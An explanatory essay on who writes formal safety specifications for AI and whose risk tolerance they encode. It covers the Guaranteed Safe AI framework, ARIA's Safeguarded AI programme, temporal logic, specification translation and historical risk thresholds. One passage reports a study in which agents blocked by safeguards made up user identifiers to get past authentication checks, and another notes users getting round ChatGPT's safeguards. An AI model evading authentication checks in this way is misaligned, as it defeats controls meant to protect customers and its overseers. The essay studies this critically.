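# Who writes formal safety specifications for AI, and whose risk tolerance they encode

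## What is a formal safety specification, and which choices does it contain?

A formal specification is a requirement written in a mathematical language so that a machine can check whether a system meets it. Engineers write them for aircraft controllers, medical-device software and parts of operating systems. A safety specification is a formal specification of which effects of a system are acceptable. It might require a robot arm to stay out of a marked zone or a drone to stay clear of buildings. Few machines are guaranteed never to violate such a requirement, so many safety specifications include a numerical limit on how often violations are acceptable, which someone has to choose.

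Several AI researchers have proposed holding advanced AI systems to specifications of this sort, using mathematical proof in addition to testing. One worry is that nobody will be able to produce the proofs. Even if they were easy to produce, it would still matter who chose the requirement and whether the people who live with the risk would have chosen the same one.

### World model, specification, verifier

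*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the proposal as a general framework. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can find dangerous behaviour, but that failing to find any does not prove there is none. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues instead want a bound on the risk, justified by an argument that outsiders can check. Their approach requires three components.

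The world model is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and how they respond to its actions. Engineers can write one by hand for an aircraft controller, but for an AI system that deals with people or a whole economy, they would probably have to learn much of it from data. The safety specification uses the model's terms to define which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that takes the system, the model and the specification and returns a guarantee. At best, the guarantee is a formal proof. Otherwise, it may be an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as the computer runs longer.

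An appendix to the paper defines this formally. A policy π is the AI system's rule for picking actions from what it has observed so far. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. It returns a set because nobody can defend a single probability for some unknowns. A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the number lies in "some permissible set".

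Risk tolerance enters through that last phrase, but the formal definition doesn't specify how much risk is tolerable. In the main text, Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the specification encode "societal risk criteria", which collective deliberation should "ideally" determine. Because the formal definition doesn't require this deliberation, a system can satisfy the definition even if one engineer chose the risk limit alone.

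A proof shows that a particular controller meets a particular specification in a particular model. To rely on that result in the real world, one has to know that the deployed controller is the one that was verified, and to trust the proof checker, the hardware and, most of all, the model. Hardware matters because attackers have broken formally verified systems through physical properties of the chips. For the model, Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for a simple case. If the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, and the specification covers n steps, then a controller that provably meets the specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

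As an example that is not from the paper, a year of hourly steps gives n = 8,760. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of error each hour, the formula gives 0.9913. Even if a proof rules out all risk inside the model, modelling errors can therefore leave a risk of up to 0.87% a year, which is 87 times a limit of 1 in 10,000. To bring that risk down to the limit, the chance of error would have to be about 1 in 88 million each hour. These risks are upper bounds, because not every modelling error causes harm. Still, a low risk limit in a proven specification is weak evidence that the actual risk is low unless the model is very accurate.

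Dalrymple and colleagues offer several replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough. One is that a model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by an appropriate amount. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out elaborate plans reliably would itself show that accurate models are possible. Their best reply is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Regulators and members of the public can then dispute those assumptions, and they count this easier democratic oversight among the main benefits. That seems right, but the oversight is limited to people who can read the formulas.

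### How to read a rule

The usual language for such rules is temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Amir Pnueli proposed it for checking computer programs in 1977. PRISM is a program that checks rules of this kind against models that include chance. A page of its manual, PRISM's *Non-probabilistic Properties*, contains this simple one:

`A [ G x<=10 ]`

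`A` means "along all paths", where a path is one course that events can take in the model. `G` means "globally", or at every moment. Placed before `x<=10`, they mean that x never rises above 10 on any path. If the rule is false, PRISM produces a counterexample, a path on which x rises above 10.

Absolute rules are hard to meet where weather, ageing equipment and people come in. The probabilistic version has the form "the probability of harm H within time T is at most ε":

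`P<=ε [ F<=T H ]`

`P` means "the probability that what follows in the brackets comes true", and `<=ε` means "is at most epsilon", the risk threshold. `F` stands for "finally", meaning at some moment from now on, and the `<=T` attached to it means "no later than time T". `H` means "harm H has happened". PRISM's *Property specification* gives a similar example, `P<0.1 [ F<=100 num_errors > 5 ]`, which means that the probability of more than 5 errors within the first 100 time units is below 0.1. PRISM's *The P operator* explains that a rule like this is true or false "in a state of a model", so it can't be checked until somebody supplies a model and a starting state.

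### An invented example: the power grid

In a hypothetical case, an AI controller balances supply and demand on a regional power grid and may disconnect whole districts when supply runs short. In the region, 20,000 people depend on medical equipment at home, such as ventilators. The grid company decides that the risk of the controller cutting them off must not exceed 1 in 10,000 a year.

That sounds like a complete instruction, but an engineer can write it down in two ways. With time in hours, `off_i` for "the controller has cut the power to person i", and an upright bar for "or", one version is a separate rule for each person i:

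`P<=0.0001 [ F<=8760 off_i ]`

The other is a single rule for the whole group:

`P<=0.0001 [ F<=8760 (off_1 | off_2 | ... | off_20000) ]`

A proof of either version would be equally sound, but the per-person version allows 2 expected losses of power a year (20,000 × 1/10,000), while the group version allows one event in 10,000 years.

How much the two rules differ in practice depends on whether people lose power together. If each person's risk is independent of the others', a controller right at the per-person limit will cut off at least one of them in about 86% of years, and to meet the group rule it would have to hold each person's yearly risk to about 1 in 200 million. If all 20,000 live in one district and always lose power together, the two rules coincide. The per-person rule also doesn't distinguish between cutting off two people every year and cutting off all 20,000 at once in one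 year out of 10,000, because both average two people a year. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a limit that does distinguish them, a "societal risk curve", which sets an allowed frequency for each size of accident.

A limit of 1 in 10,000 means very little without a unit of exposure and a time span. The table shows how changing these changes what the limit permits for these 20,000 people.

| The limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to | What it permits on average |
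|---|---|
| each person, each day | 730 losses of power a year |
| anyone in the group, at each five-minute decision | about 10 events a year |
| each person, each year | 2 losses of power a year |
| each person, over a controller's 20-year life | 1 loss of power in 10 years |
| anyone in the group, each year | 1 event in 10,000 years |

An "event" here may cut off one person or all of them.

Somebody also has to decide which harms count. Under the rules above, the harm is a power cut. The patients presumably fear an interruption that outlasts the battery, a night in hospital, or death. A power cut is a proxy for these harms, and engineers like it because a machine can measure it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can track harm well in normal conditions but stop tracking it once a system optimises against the proxy. Here, the controller might lower the voltage across a district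 instead of disconnecting it. Nobody would be disconnected, but some of the equipment would stop working.

A formal safety specification also contains a choice about whose harms count, and for anyone the formula leaves out, the permitted risk is in effect 100%. The 20,000 are presumably the people on a register. A patient who came home with a ventilator last week may not be on it. An elderly couple who need a fan to cope with a heatwave, but have no medical equipment, are not on it either.

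The baseline for comparison is easier to miss. As they stand, the rules count only what the controller does, so a controller that never disconnects anybody passes perfectly, even if the whole grid then collapses. A more careful author would compare outcomes. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the first thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, gives a sample specification that does this. Slightly simplified, it runs:

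`E( exists v: Harmed(v) under AIController and not Harmed(v) under DoNothing ) < 0.0001`

In words, the formula requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that some person, v, is harmed with the AI in control but would not have been harmed had the AI done nothing. That probability is taken over all the ways the unknowns might turn out. The formula is only an illustration, but it already contains several decisions. "Exists" makes the limit apply to the group as a whole. The formula gives no time span, so the model must supply one. The baseline for judging harm is inaction by the AI.

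The `DoNothing` baseline gives odd results on the grid. Suppose that on a freezing evening inaction would black out the entire region. All 20,000 patients would be harmed under `DoNothing`, so the controller could cut off any of them without breaching the limit. If the baseline were instead the present human operators, who perhaps disconnect an industrial estate first, any patient they would have spared would count toward the limit if the controller cut them off. The sample formula also ignores people the controller saves, so one newly harmed person counts the same whether the controller rescued a thousand others or none.

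Dalrymple and colleagues sketch another option in an appendix, where an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default level of wellbeing and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. The default is part of the model and depends on context, so whoever writes the model sets it. If each district's default is the service it has had so far, a village at the end of an unreliable line has a low default, and an outage there may no longer count as harm.

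The assumed environment includes how cold the winters get, how many households have charged their batteries, and whether anyone is attacking the control system. People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This is cautious, but if the specification's author allows households to do anything, there may be no controller that passes. If the author allows only typical behaviour, the proof doesn't cover what happens when households behave unusually.

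Finally, rules can conflict. The controller must keep the grid stable, keep the patients connected, and perhaps follow a rota so that no district bears more than its share of cuts, and some evenings it cannot do all three. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues point to "rulebooks", sets of rules ranked by which gives way to which. On the grid, whoever writes the ranking decides who loses power first. The ranking need not be complete. Where it leaves two rules unranked, something else has to decide between them, such as a tie-break that a programmer added for convenience.

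### Verification, validation and risk tolerance

Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, while validation means showing that the specification matches what people need. An author can get every choice in the grid example wrong, and verification will still succeed.

In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) describes the gap between what people intend when they deploy an AI system and the concrete specifications that developers work from. Because of this gap, which widens as systems become more general, engineers and regulators struggle even to state a testable safety requirement. Mistakes in turning words into formulas add to the problem. Habli defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI, and then asks to whom the risk is acceptable, "and given what else".

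Risk tolerance is how much risk of a given harm a person or group will accept for a given benefit. A patient on a ventilator might accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year if the AI controller makes large blackouts rarer, but refuse the same risk if it only takes a few pounds off everybody's bill. In the second case, 20,000 people bear the risk while the whole region benefits. Habli holds that acceptability is a social notion, not a technical one, and that affected people, or representatives they trust, need a real part in the decision.

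Validation needs evidence about people, which no theorem can supply. Computers can help gather it, for instance by generating cases where two candidate specifications give different results, a use Dalrymple and colleagues foresee for AI. The freezing evening is such a case, and a patient can have a view on it without reading any formal logic.

### Where the approach stands

ARIA's £59 million programme, also called Safeguarded AI, is a large public attempt to build the tools, and it has changed direction since it began. Dalrymple's 2024 plan centred on a "gatekeeper". Advanced AI models would help experts write world models and specifications and would search for proofs. A small trusted program would check the proofs, and an AI system would go into use only if its proof passed. The intended demonstrations included balancing electricity grids. The larger hope was an international consensus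 to use powerful AI only with such safeguards.

By late November 2025, ARIA had stopped the machine-learning part of the plan, having decided to do so shortly before applications closed. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities he had planned to fund would probably arrive anyway. Ammann, who had replaced him as director by May 2026, writes in that month's second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18 million for this work went to the tools instead and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. According to the programme's web page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA has dropped its planned second round of physical applications and now considers one of its starting hypotheses falsified, namely that high-risk AI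 with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available.

The first applications are now in cybersecurity, with eight funded projects. Ammann cites a good precedent, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA in which formally verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, held up against sustained attack by testers on real systems, among them a manned helicopter. The tools might still be used for grid balancing one day. Starting with cybersecurity postpones the hardest cases of deciding whose risk tolerance counts. A firewall specification doesn't need to set how many patients may lose power, but it does need to assume an environment. On its page for applicants to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA asks for proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and somebody has to decide which attackers to leave out.

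The form of the specifications has not changed much. Ammann describes them as probabilistic temporal-logic claims and counterfactual queries, such as an upper limit on harm relative to doing nothing. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes a proof certificate as an argument that a controller combined with a world model satisfies its specification. But where people put their effort has changed. Proofs used to take the most effort, and that effort rose steeply with the size of the system. If AI agents take over the search and a small program checks the results, nobody has to read the proofs. Then, as Ammann puts it, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people must audit those.

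She lists acceptable levels of risk among the choices that specifications contain, and the thesis includes a strand of work on how affected people might deliberate over them. The thesis also describes success as a small human team that can steer and audit a much larger fleet of AI agents. The group that writes and checks specifications would then stay small as more systems came to depend on them.

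## Who writes specifications, and what do they decide when they turn words into formulas?

Researchers usually assume that software engineers write formal specifications. In a report from a Dagstuhl computer-science seminar, Chechik, Kang and colleagues add that these engineers may lack training in specification languages. They also find that researchers understand little about what makes a specification correct or how to check it against what its user meant.

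A requirement usually starts as a sentence in a technical standard, a company rulebook, a statute or a conversation with a client. An engineer, or lately a language model, then rewrites it as a formula. This rewriting takes judgment, so it matters who does it.

### Four routes from words to formulas

In the oldest arrangement, people who know the machine write specifications with people who know the logic. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) is an example from automated driving. The researchers translated the critical traffic scenarios in ISO 34502, an international standard, into signal temporal logic (STL), which can describe quantities that change continuously, such as speed and distance. They wrote a trial formula, and a program called STL Debugger generated an example of behaviour that satisfied it. If the example differed from what they had in mind,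 they revised the formula and tried again. They found the tool useful even for people with a background in logic, including themselves. They judged whether a formula was correct by their own reading of the standard, which may differ from that of the committee that wrote it.

Some newer specifications start from company policy. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in AI agents, which are systems where a language model chooses and carries out actions such as looking up an account or moving money. A typical rule requires the agent to authenticate a user before reading that user's data. One of the systems covered, AgentSpec, gives developers a small language for writing such rules and choosing whether the software blocks, logs or redirects an action that would break one. Another, Agent-C, enforces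 rules about the order of actions, and its developers tested it on retail and airline tasks.

Legal text is a third source of specifications. Governments have long turned benefit and tax rules into software, and Dantas and colleagues suggest turning privacy and financial regulations into specifications for AI agents. Language models would translate the text, and experts would validate the result. Nobody in the literature they reviewed has done this at scale.

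Language models also draft formulas from ordinary instructions. The program NL2LTL matches each instruction to one of a set of formula templates, while NL2Spec has the user clarify ambiguous requirements. In a related method that needs no written requirement, software takes recordings of an agent at work, each labelled safe or unsafe, and infers a formula that separates the two groups. Whoever labels the recordings is then writing the rule, perhaps without knowing it.

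Machine drafting will probably grow, because there are far more uses for agents than people trained in formal methods. Ammann wants ARIA's tools to let people and AI systems write specifications together, and to help stakeholders put requirements into words when the relevant knowledge is tacit or spread over several parties. So far, researchers have put more work into checking specifications than into obtaining them. Dantas and colleagues count 15 of the 38 studies as mainly about verification and only 8 as mainly about specification.

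### Authorship as power

Dantas and colleagues describe specification as "a power structure", because whoever writes the specification determines what an agent may do. They argue that rules drawn from company policy may protect the business in ways that harm its users, and that rules drawn from regulation may lag behind what the technology can do. They give no examples of either problem.

A specification based on a company's policy can protect the company at its customers' expense. Suppose an airline tells its agent never to pay a refund without a document proving that the flight was cancelled. The airline considers this a safety rule because it prevents fraud and mistaken refunds by the model. But a passenger whose flight was cancelled and who never received the document suffers a harm that the formula leaves out. Even if the engineer didn't intend this, a faithful translation preserves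 the policy's purpose of protecting the airline. The translation may also make the policy stricter, because a clerk can make an exception for an obvious case, while software that checks every action can't unless the rule includes that exception.

The point about regulation is weaker because, although laws lag, a legislature answers to the people its rules affect, and a company's policy team mostly doesn't. An outdated rule can also be too strict as easily as too lax. Dantas and colleagues propose public libraries of specifications with named authors and version histories, which would at least let outsiders see who wrote each rule.

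They also warn of a "completeness illusion", in which people expect an agent to be safe because it is certified to meet a specification, even if the specification leaves out important harms. One study they review illustrates this, although it isn't about certificates. It tested safeguards on τ-Bench, a set of simulated tasks in which agents deal with customers under a written policy. The safeguards blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. When a safeguard blocked the direct route, the agents made up user identifiers to get past the authentication checks. A certificate about individual actions could have been nearly perfect and still given customers almost no information about whether the agent would handle their booking properly.

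These figures come from only one study, with two models, and Dantas and colleagues give them their lowest certainty rating. The distinction between safe actions and a safe outcome doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Dantas and colleagues recommend presenting a certificate as a partial guarantee, limited by how complete the specification is. For the invented power grid, the certificate would have to state that it covers only patients on the register and only power cuts that the controller itself makes.

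### How well do language models translate?

Dantas and colleagues report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations on one benchmark had the right meaning. The benchmark, from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), covers planning problems, not safety rules. A model reads a description of a starting situation and a goal, such as blocks on a table that a robot hand should stack into one tower, and has to write both in PDDL, a formal language that planning programs can read. The benchmark has 145,918 pairs of descriptions and correct translations from three simple domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.

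One goal can have many correct formulations, so Zuo and colleagues wrote an algorithm that decides whether two PDDL files describe the same problem. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, translated descriptions into PDDL, 96.1% of its translations were valid, 94.4% described a solvable problem, and only 24.8% described the right one. The best result, 34.2%, came from a smaller open model that the researchers had trained further on such translations. In most cases, a planning program would have returned a correct plan for the wrong problem. Similarly, if a rule is mistranslated, a verifier can correctly prove that a system meets the wrong rule.

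These percentages are weak evidence of how well current models would translate safety rules. The tested models are two years old, and newer ones presumably do better. Many of the errors were also about form, because the models kept adding object types, which many published PDDL examples use but these domains did not. Accuracy rose a lot when Zuo and colleagues ignored that mistake. But the test was also easier than real work, because every description had a known right answer, which a sentence like "keep the patients connected" does not have.

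For translation into temporal logic, Dantas and colleagues cite accuracies from 44.4% to 86.11%, depending on how the system handled ambiguity. They found no study with an error rate below 10% in open-ended domains. If asking the user raises accuracy, that is partly because the original sentence lacked information the formula needed. A system that doesn't ask fills in that information itself.

Human translators face the same ambiguity. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students to write formulas about a panel of coloured lights. For "Blue will turn on", the researchers expected a formula meaning that the blue light is on now or at some later time. Some students wrote that it is off now and comes on later. The researchers classed this as a reasonable reading that they had not intended, and in one survey they put 18 answers in that class. If the promise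 were "the power will come back on", a house that never lost power would satisfy the first reading but not the second.

### Turning law into code

Legally trained people can encode the same statute differently, even though lawyers draft statutes carefully and courts have developed methods for reading them. In *Converting Copyright Legislation into Machine-executable Code* (2021), Witt, Huggins and colleagues had coders with legal training separately encode the same Australian copyright provisions over two weeks. The coders' versions were considerably more alike when they first agreed on the key legal terms, but they still interpreted the text differently. Witt and colleagues attribute the differences to the difficulty of statutory interpretation, the level of detail that coders chose and the limits of the coding language. They also distinguish code that follows the conventions of its language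 from code that matches the meaning of the statute, which is close to the difference between verification and validation.

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, watched fifteen teams build software from a bankruptcy statute. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and six also had legal experts. Most of the resulting tools gave wrong legal advice, including many from the mixed teams, and the participants did not notice the errors. The tools also tended to apply a harsher standard than the law does, which shifts the burden onto people in bankruptcy, although nobody on the teams had decided to do this. The study covered only fifteen teams and one statute, so it can't show how common this tendency is elsewhere.

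Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes how programmers who built Colorado's benefits system put more than 900 incorrect rules into it between 2004 and 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast cancer because of income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law contained. Citron objects partly because an agency must normally publish a proposal and take comments before changing such a rule, whereas here a programmer changed it by writing a line of code. The patients had no chance to object, and they could not easily find out why the system had refused them.

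These cases involve ordinary program code, not temporal logic. A formal specification might have helped in Colorado, because a short list of rules is easier to inspect than a large program, provided the people inspecting it understand the rules.

### Can people check a finished formula?

Greenman and colleagues began their research after a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing temporal logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They then ran four rounds of surveys, three with students on a university logic course and one with 29 researchers who had used temporal logic. Participants explained short formulas in English and wrote formulas for English sentences. The first round was exploratory, and the table shows the wrong answers from the later rounds.

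| Group | Formula to English, wrong | English to formula, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Writing formulas was harder than reading them for every group. The researchers answered only two writing questions each, so their 28% comes from 58 answers. They were also unpaid volunteers answering a survey, not engineers checking their work with software. Still, most of them worked at least partly in formal methods, and the formulas were much shorter than a real specification.

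The most common writing error was leaving out an "always". For example, an engineer might want a power grid to keep a patient's power on from the moment their battery runs low. With `G` for "always" and `=>` for "implies", the correct formula is `G (low => G on)`. Leaving out the second `G` gives `G (low => on)`, which requires power only while the battery is low. A controller could then cut the patient off as soon as the battery had recharged a little.

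In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can tell if a specification guarantees the intended result. Their 62 participants, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, each judged 30 cases from a simple game of capture the flag. Each case paired a position in the game with a specification for the blue team's moves. Participants had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win the game for blue, whether some of those plans would let blue lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

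On average, the participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing among the three answers would score about 33%, and answering "valid" every time would score about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. The participants leaned toward approval. They judged valid specifications correctly more often than not, but were usually wrong when a specification allowed blue to lose. Wrongly approving a specification is the worse kind of mistake for safety, because the approved rule permits the harm.

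Neither translating the symbols into English nor presenting the rule as a decision tree significantly changed accuracy, although people preferred the English. The notation is therefore only part of the difficulty. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants stopped after finding one winning plan, when they needed to consider every plan the rule allowed. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so a patient who asked one of them whether the rule was safe would learn little from how sure they sounded.

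The game was new to everyone, and a wrong answer would hurt no one, so the percentages don't carry over directly to professional reviewers. They are still a reason not to assume that people find formal rules easy to understand. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed formal rules were interpretable in this way, and none had tested the claim on anyone besides their own authors.

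Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also titled *STL*, tried active learning, a teaching method in which people practise on problems. Average accuracy was 65%, but participants who practised, with or without feedback, did no better than those who didn't, so the training can't explain the gain over the earlier 45%.

Tools that use examples seem more promising. Siu and colleagues suggest showing example runs beside each specification, or asking people which of several specifications is right, so that approving is no longer the easiest response. Ammann wants auditing tools to search for edge cases and hidden assumptions and show them to human reviewers. The evidence that such tools work is thin. Dantas and colleagues mention a 2025 study of VeriPlan, a planning tool with a built-in model checker, in which the checker improved users' plans and their satisfaction. The study had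 12 participants, and making a better plan with a checker's help is a different task from judging whether the checker's rules are right.

### Inductive risk and the blank threshold

Writing a specification also requires judgements about evidence. An engineer who assumes that home batteries last four hours has some data but cannot be certain, and the assumption affects how many patients will be in danger. Philosophers of science call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting such a claim "inductive risk", and they disagree about whether an expert can manage it without making value judgements.

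Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Showing that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of some ingredient should take more evidence than showing that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Whoever decides that the evidence is sufficient is therefore also deciding which errors are worse. If the engineer assumes that the batteries last four hours and they last only two, the patients are harmed, but if the engineer assumes two hours and they last four, the grid company pays for precautions it didn't need.

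Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the decision to those who must act on it. He reasoned that the same hypothesis can inform many decisions, which may require different amounts of evidence. The evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus may be good enough for use on animals but not on children. Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief isn't the same as accepting a statement about it.

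Jeffrey seems right about that, but he assumes that no such decision went into producing the evidence. Douglas questioned this in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of whether dioxins cause cancer. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Someone has to decide how to classify the borderline slides before anyone can calculate a probability, and counting them as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous and favours stricter regulation.

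An engineer writing a formal specification can follow Jeffrey's advice almost literally by leaving ε blank in the rule `P<=ε [ F<=T H ]`. The engineer writes `P=?` in place of `P<=ε`, and PRISM calculates the probability of harm instead of checking whether the rule is true. A panel of patients or a regulator then decides whether that probability is acceptable. This transfers power to them from the engineer, who can no longer choose a convenient limit and present it as a technical necessity.

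The engineer still influences how the panel sees the risk by choosing whether the formula covers one patient or the whole group. For the grid controller with independent risks, the panel sees 0.0001 in the first case and 0.86 in the second. A panel that accepts a risk of 0.0001 might well refuse one of 0.86.

The engineer also decides how to turn evidence into a number. If the model is too large for an exact calculation, the engineer might simulate 30,000 years for one patient and find that the controller never cuts the power. The true risk could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound on it is just under 1 in 10,000, and a 99% upper bound is about 1.5 in 10,000. If the engineer instead starts by treating every possible probability as equally likely and then updates on the simulations, the expected risk is 0.33 in 10,000. Against a panel limit of 1 in 10,000, the controller fails on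 the 99% bound, narrowly passes on the 95% bound and passes easily on the expected risk. By choosing between the two bounds, the engineer decides how much to guard against approving a dangerous controller, which is Rudner's point again. Jeffrey would prefer the expected risk, but it depends on the engineer's starting assumption.

The engineer made other choices earlier, such as what counts as harm and which household behaviour and winters to include in the model, and at some point stopped looking for errors in it. The panel also sees only the controllers that somebody built. If a more cautious design would have halved the risk for a small rise in bills, but nobody developed it, the panel has no figures for it.

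A defender of Jeffrey could answer that the engineer should leave these choices blank as well and report a probability for every combination. This is easy for some choices, because once the model exists, a computer can recalculate the risk for a day, a year or a controller's lifetime, for one patient or for all of them. But six choices with three options each give 729 numbers, and somebody has to decide which of them the panel sees first. New definitions of harm, or new assumptions about how people behave, may require a new model. The engineer also has to notice a choice before leaving it open. The teams working on the bankruptcy statute did not notice that their software was harsher than the law, so they could not have asked anyone else to decide whether it should be.

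## How did other hazardous industries decide how much risk is acceptable?

If an engineer leaves the risk threshold in a specification blank, someone else has to choose it. Regulators of reactors, chemical plants and aircraft have chosen such thresholds for decades, and people who write about AI risk often cite them as precedents. Anyone borrowing one would benefit from knowing where it came from.

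In *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), William Lowrance separated measuring a risk from judging safety. Scientists measure a risk by finding out how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, but Lowrance considered whether that risk is acceptable a matter of personal and social values. He defined a thing as safe if people judge its risks acceptable, so two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a reactor is safe. According to Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, the threshold for reactor failure is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year in the United States and 1 in 100,000 in France. This gap presumably reflects different judgments about acceptable risk more than disagreement about reactor physics.

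### Reading the answer off accident statistics

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, made much the same distinction as Lowrance. He held that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk, according to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025). In 1969 he used accident records to infer society's own judgment, a method called revealed preferences. He reasoned that if people have long lived with a certain death rate from cars or power stations, that rate shows roughly how much risk they accept for the benefit.

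Starr plotted the risk of death from several activities against the monetary value of their benefits. People seemed to accept risks about 1,000 times as great from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones. The risk they accepted seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, and they seemed to judge other risks against the death rate from disease. Starr stated his assumptions that national accident records show consistent patterns and that the preferences behind them last long enough to be useful for prediction.

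Otway and Cohen repeated the analysis with Starr's data in *Revealed Preferences* (1975) and got different curves. For voluntary activities, risk rose with roughly the square of the benefit (a power of 1.8). The involuntary curve rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefit, so their position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. Without that point, involuntary risk rose with the sixth power of the benefit. Two curves of such different steepness cross, so they can't differ by a factor of 1,000 at every level of benefit. It's also odd to count driving and flying as involuntary.

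The benefit estimates were just as uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much national income would disappear without it. Otway and Cohen used the industry's output to estimate about $100, and didn't claim that either figure was right. Under Starr's cube rule, a tenfold difference in benefit changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, as large as the gap he found between voluntary and involuntary risks.

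Starr had hedged his results, and Otway and Cohen agreed that personal control probably affects which risks people accept. They objected to others quoting the formulas almost as laws of behaviour.

### Asking people

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked people directly how much risk they would accept, a method known as expressed preferences. They had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and give an acceptable level of risk for each.

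The study's participants generally considered current risks too high, which is a problem for anyone who infers acceptance from existing death rates. They saw little relation between an activity's current risks and its benefits, but they would have accepted higher risks from more beneficial activities. So the study supported Starr's idea that people will take more risk for more benefit, but not his assumption that existing risks already reflect that trade-off. The findings are limited because the participants were members of one civic organisation, not a sample of the public, and didn't have to pay for the extra safety they wanted.

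*Rating the Risks*, which also used a list of 30 hazards, helps explain why experts and the public disagree. The experts' ratings followed annual deaths so closely that the experts seem to have treated "risk" and "deaths per year" as the same thing. Laypeople's ratings were only moderately related to annual deaths. The researchers could predict the ratings of two lay groups almost perfectly from how much people dreaded a hazard, how likely they thought a mishap was to be fatal, and how many deaths they expected in normal and disastrous years.

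Nuclear power shows how facts and values mix in such ratings. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from it in a disastrous year, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 1 in 2 million a year for 100 reactors. That figure excludes later cancers, but much of the gap is still a factual disagreement that better measurement might settle. But considering one disaster with 1,000 deaths worse than 1,000 separate deaths is a value judgment, which a regulator can't correct with better statistics.

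### Britain's tolerability framework

The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published its tolerability framework in the late 1980s, after the public inquiry into a proposed nuclear reactor, Sizewell B, called for guidance on how much risk was tolerable. Risks above the framework's upper limit are unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances, and risks below its lower limit are "broadly acceptable". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives these limits as a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million for a member of the public near a nuclear plant. HSE set the upper limit for workers ten times higher, at 1 in 1,000.

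Between the limits, an operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This means adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth. The test goes back to a 1949 court case about a miner's death.

Suppose 1,000 neighbours of a plant each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of being killed by it each year, and a new valve would halve that risk for 20 years. On average, the valve would prevent a tenth of a death (1,000 × 0.000005 × 20). If the regulator values preventing one death at £2 million, the valve is worth £200,000. The operator would probably have to buy it at £300,000, because the cost isn't grossly out of proportion to the benefit, but probably not at £5 million. Somebody has to choose the £2 million figure and decide how far the cost may exceed the benefit before the disproportion is "gross".

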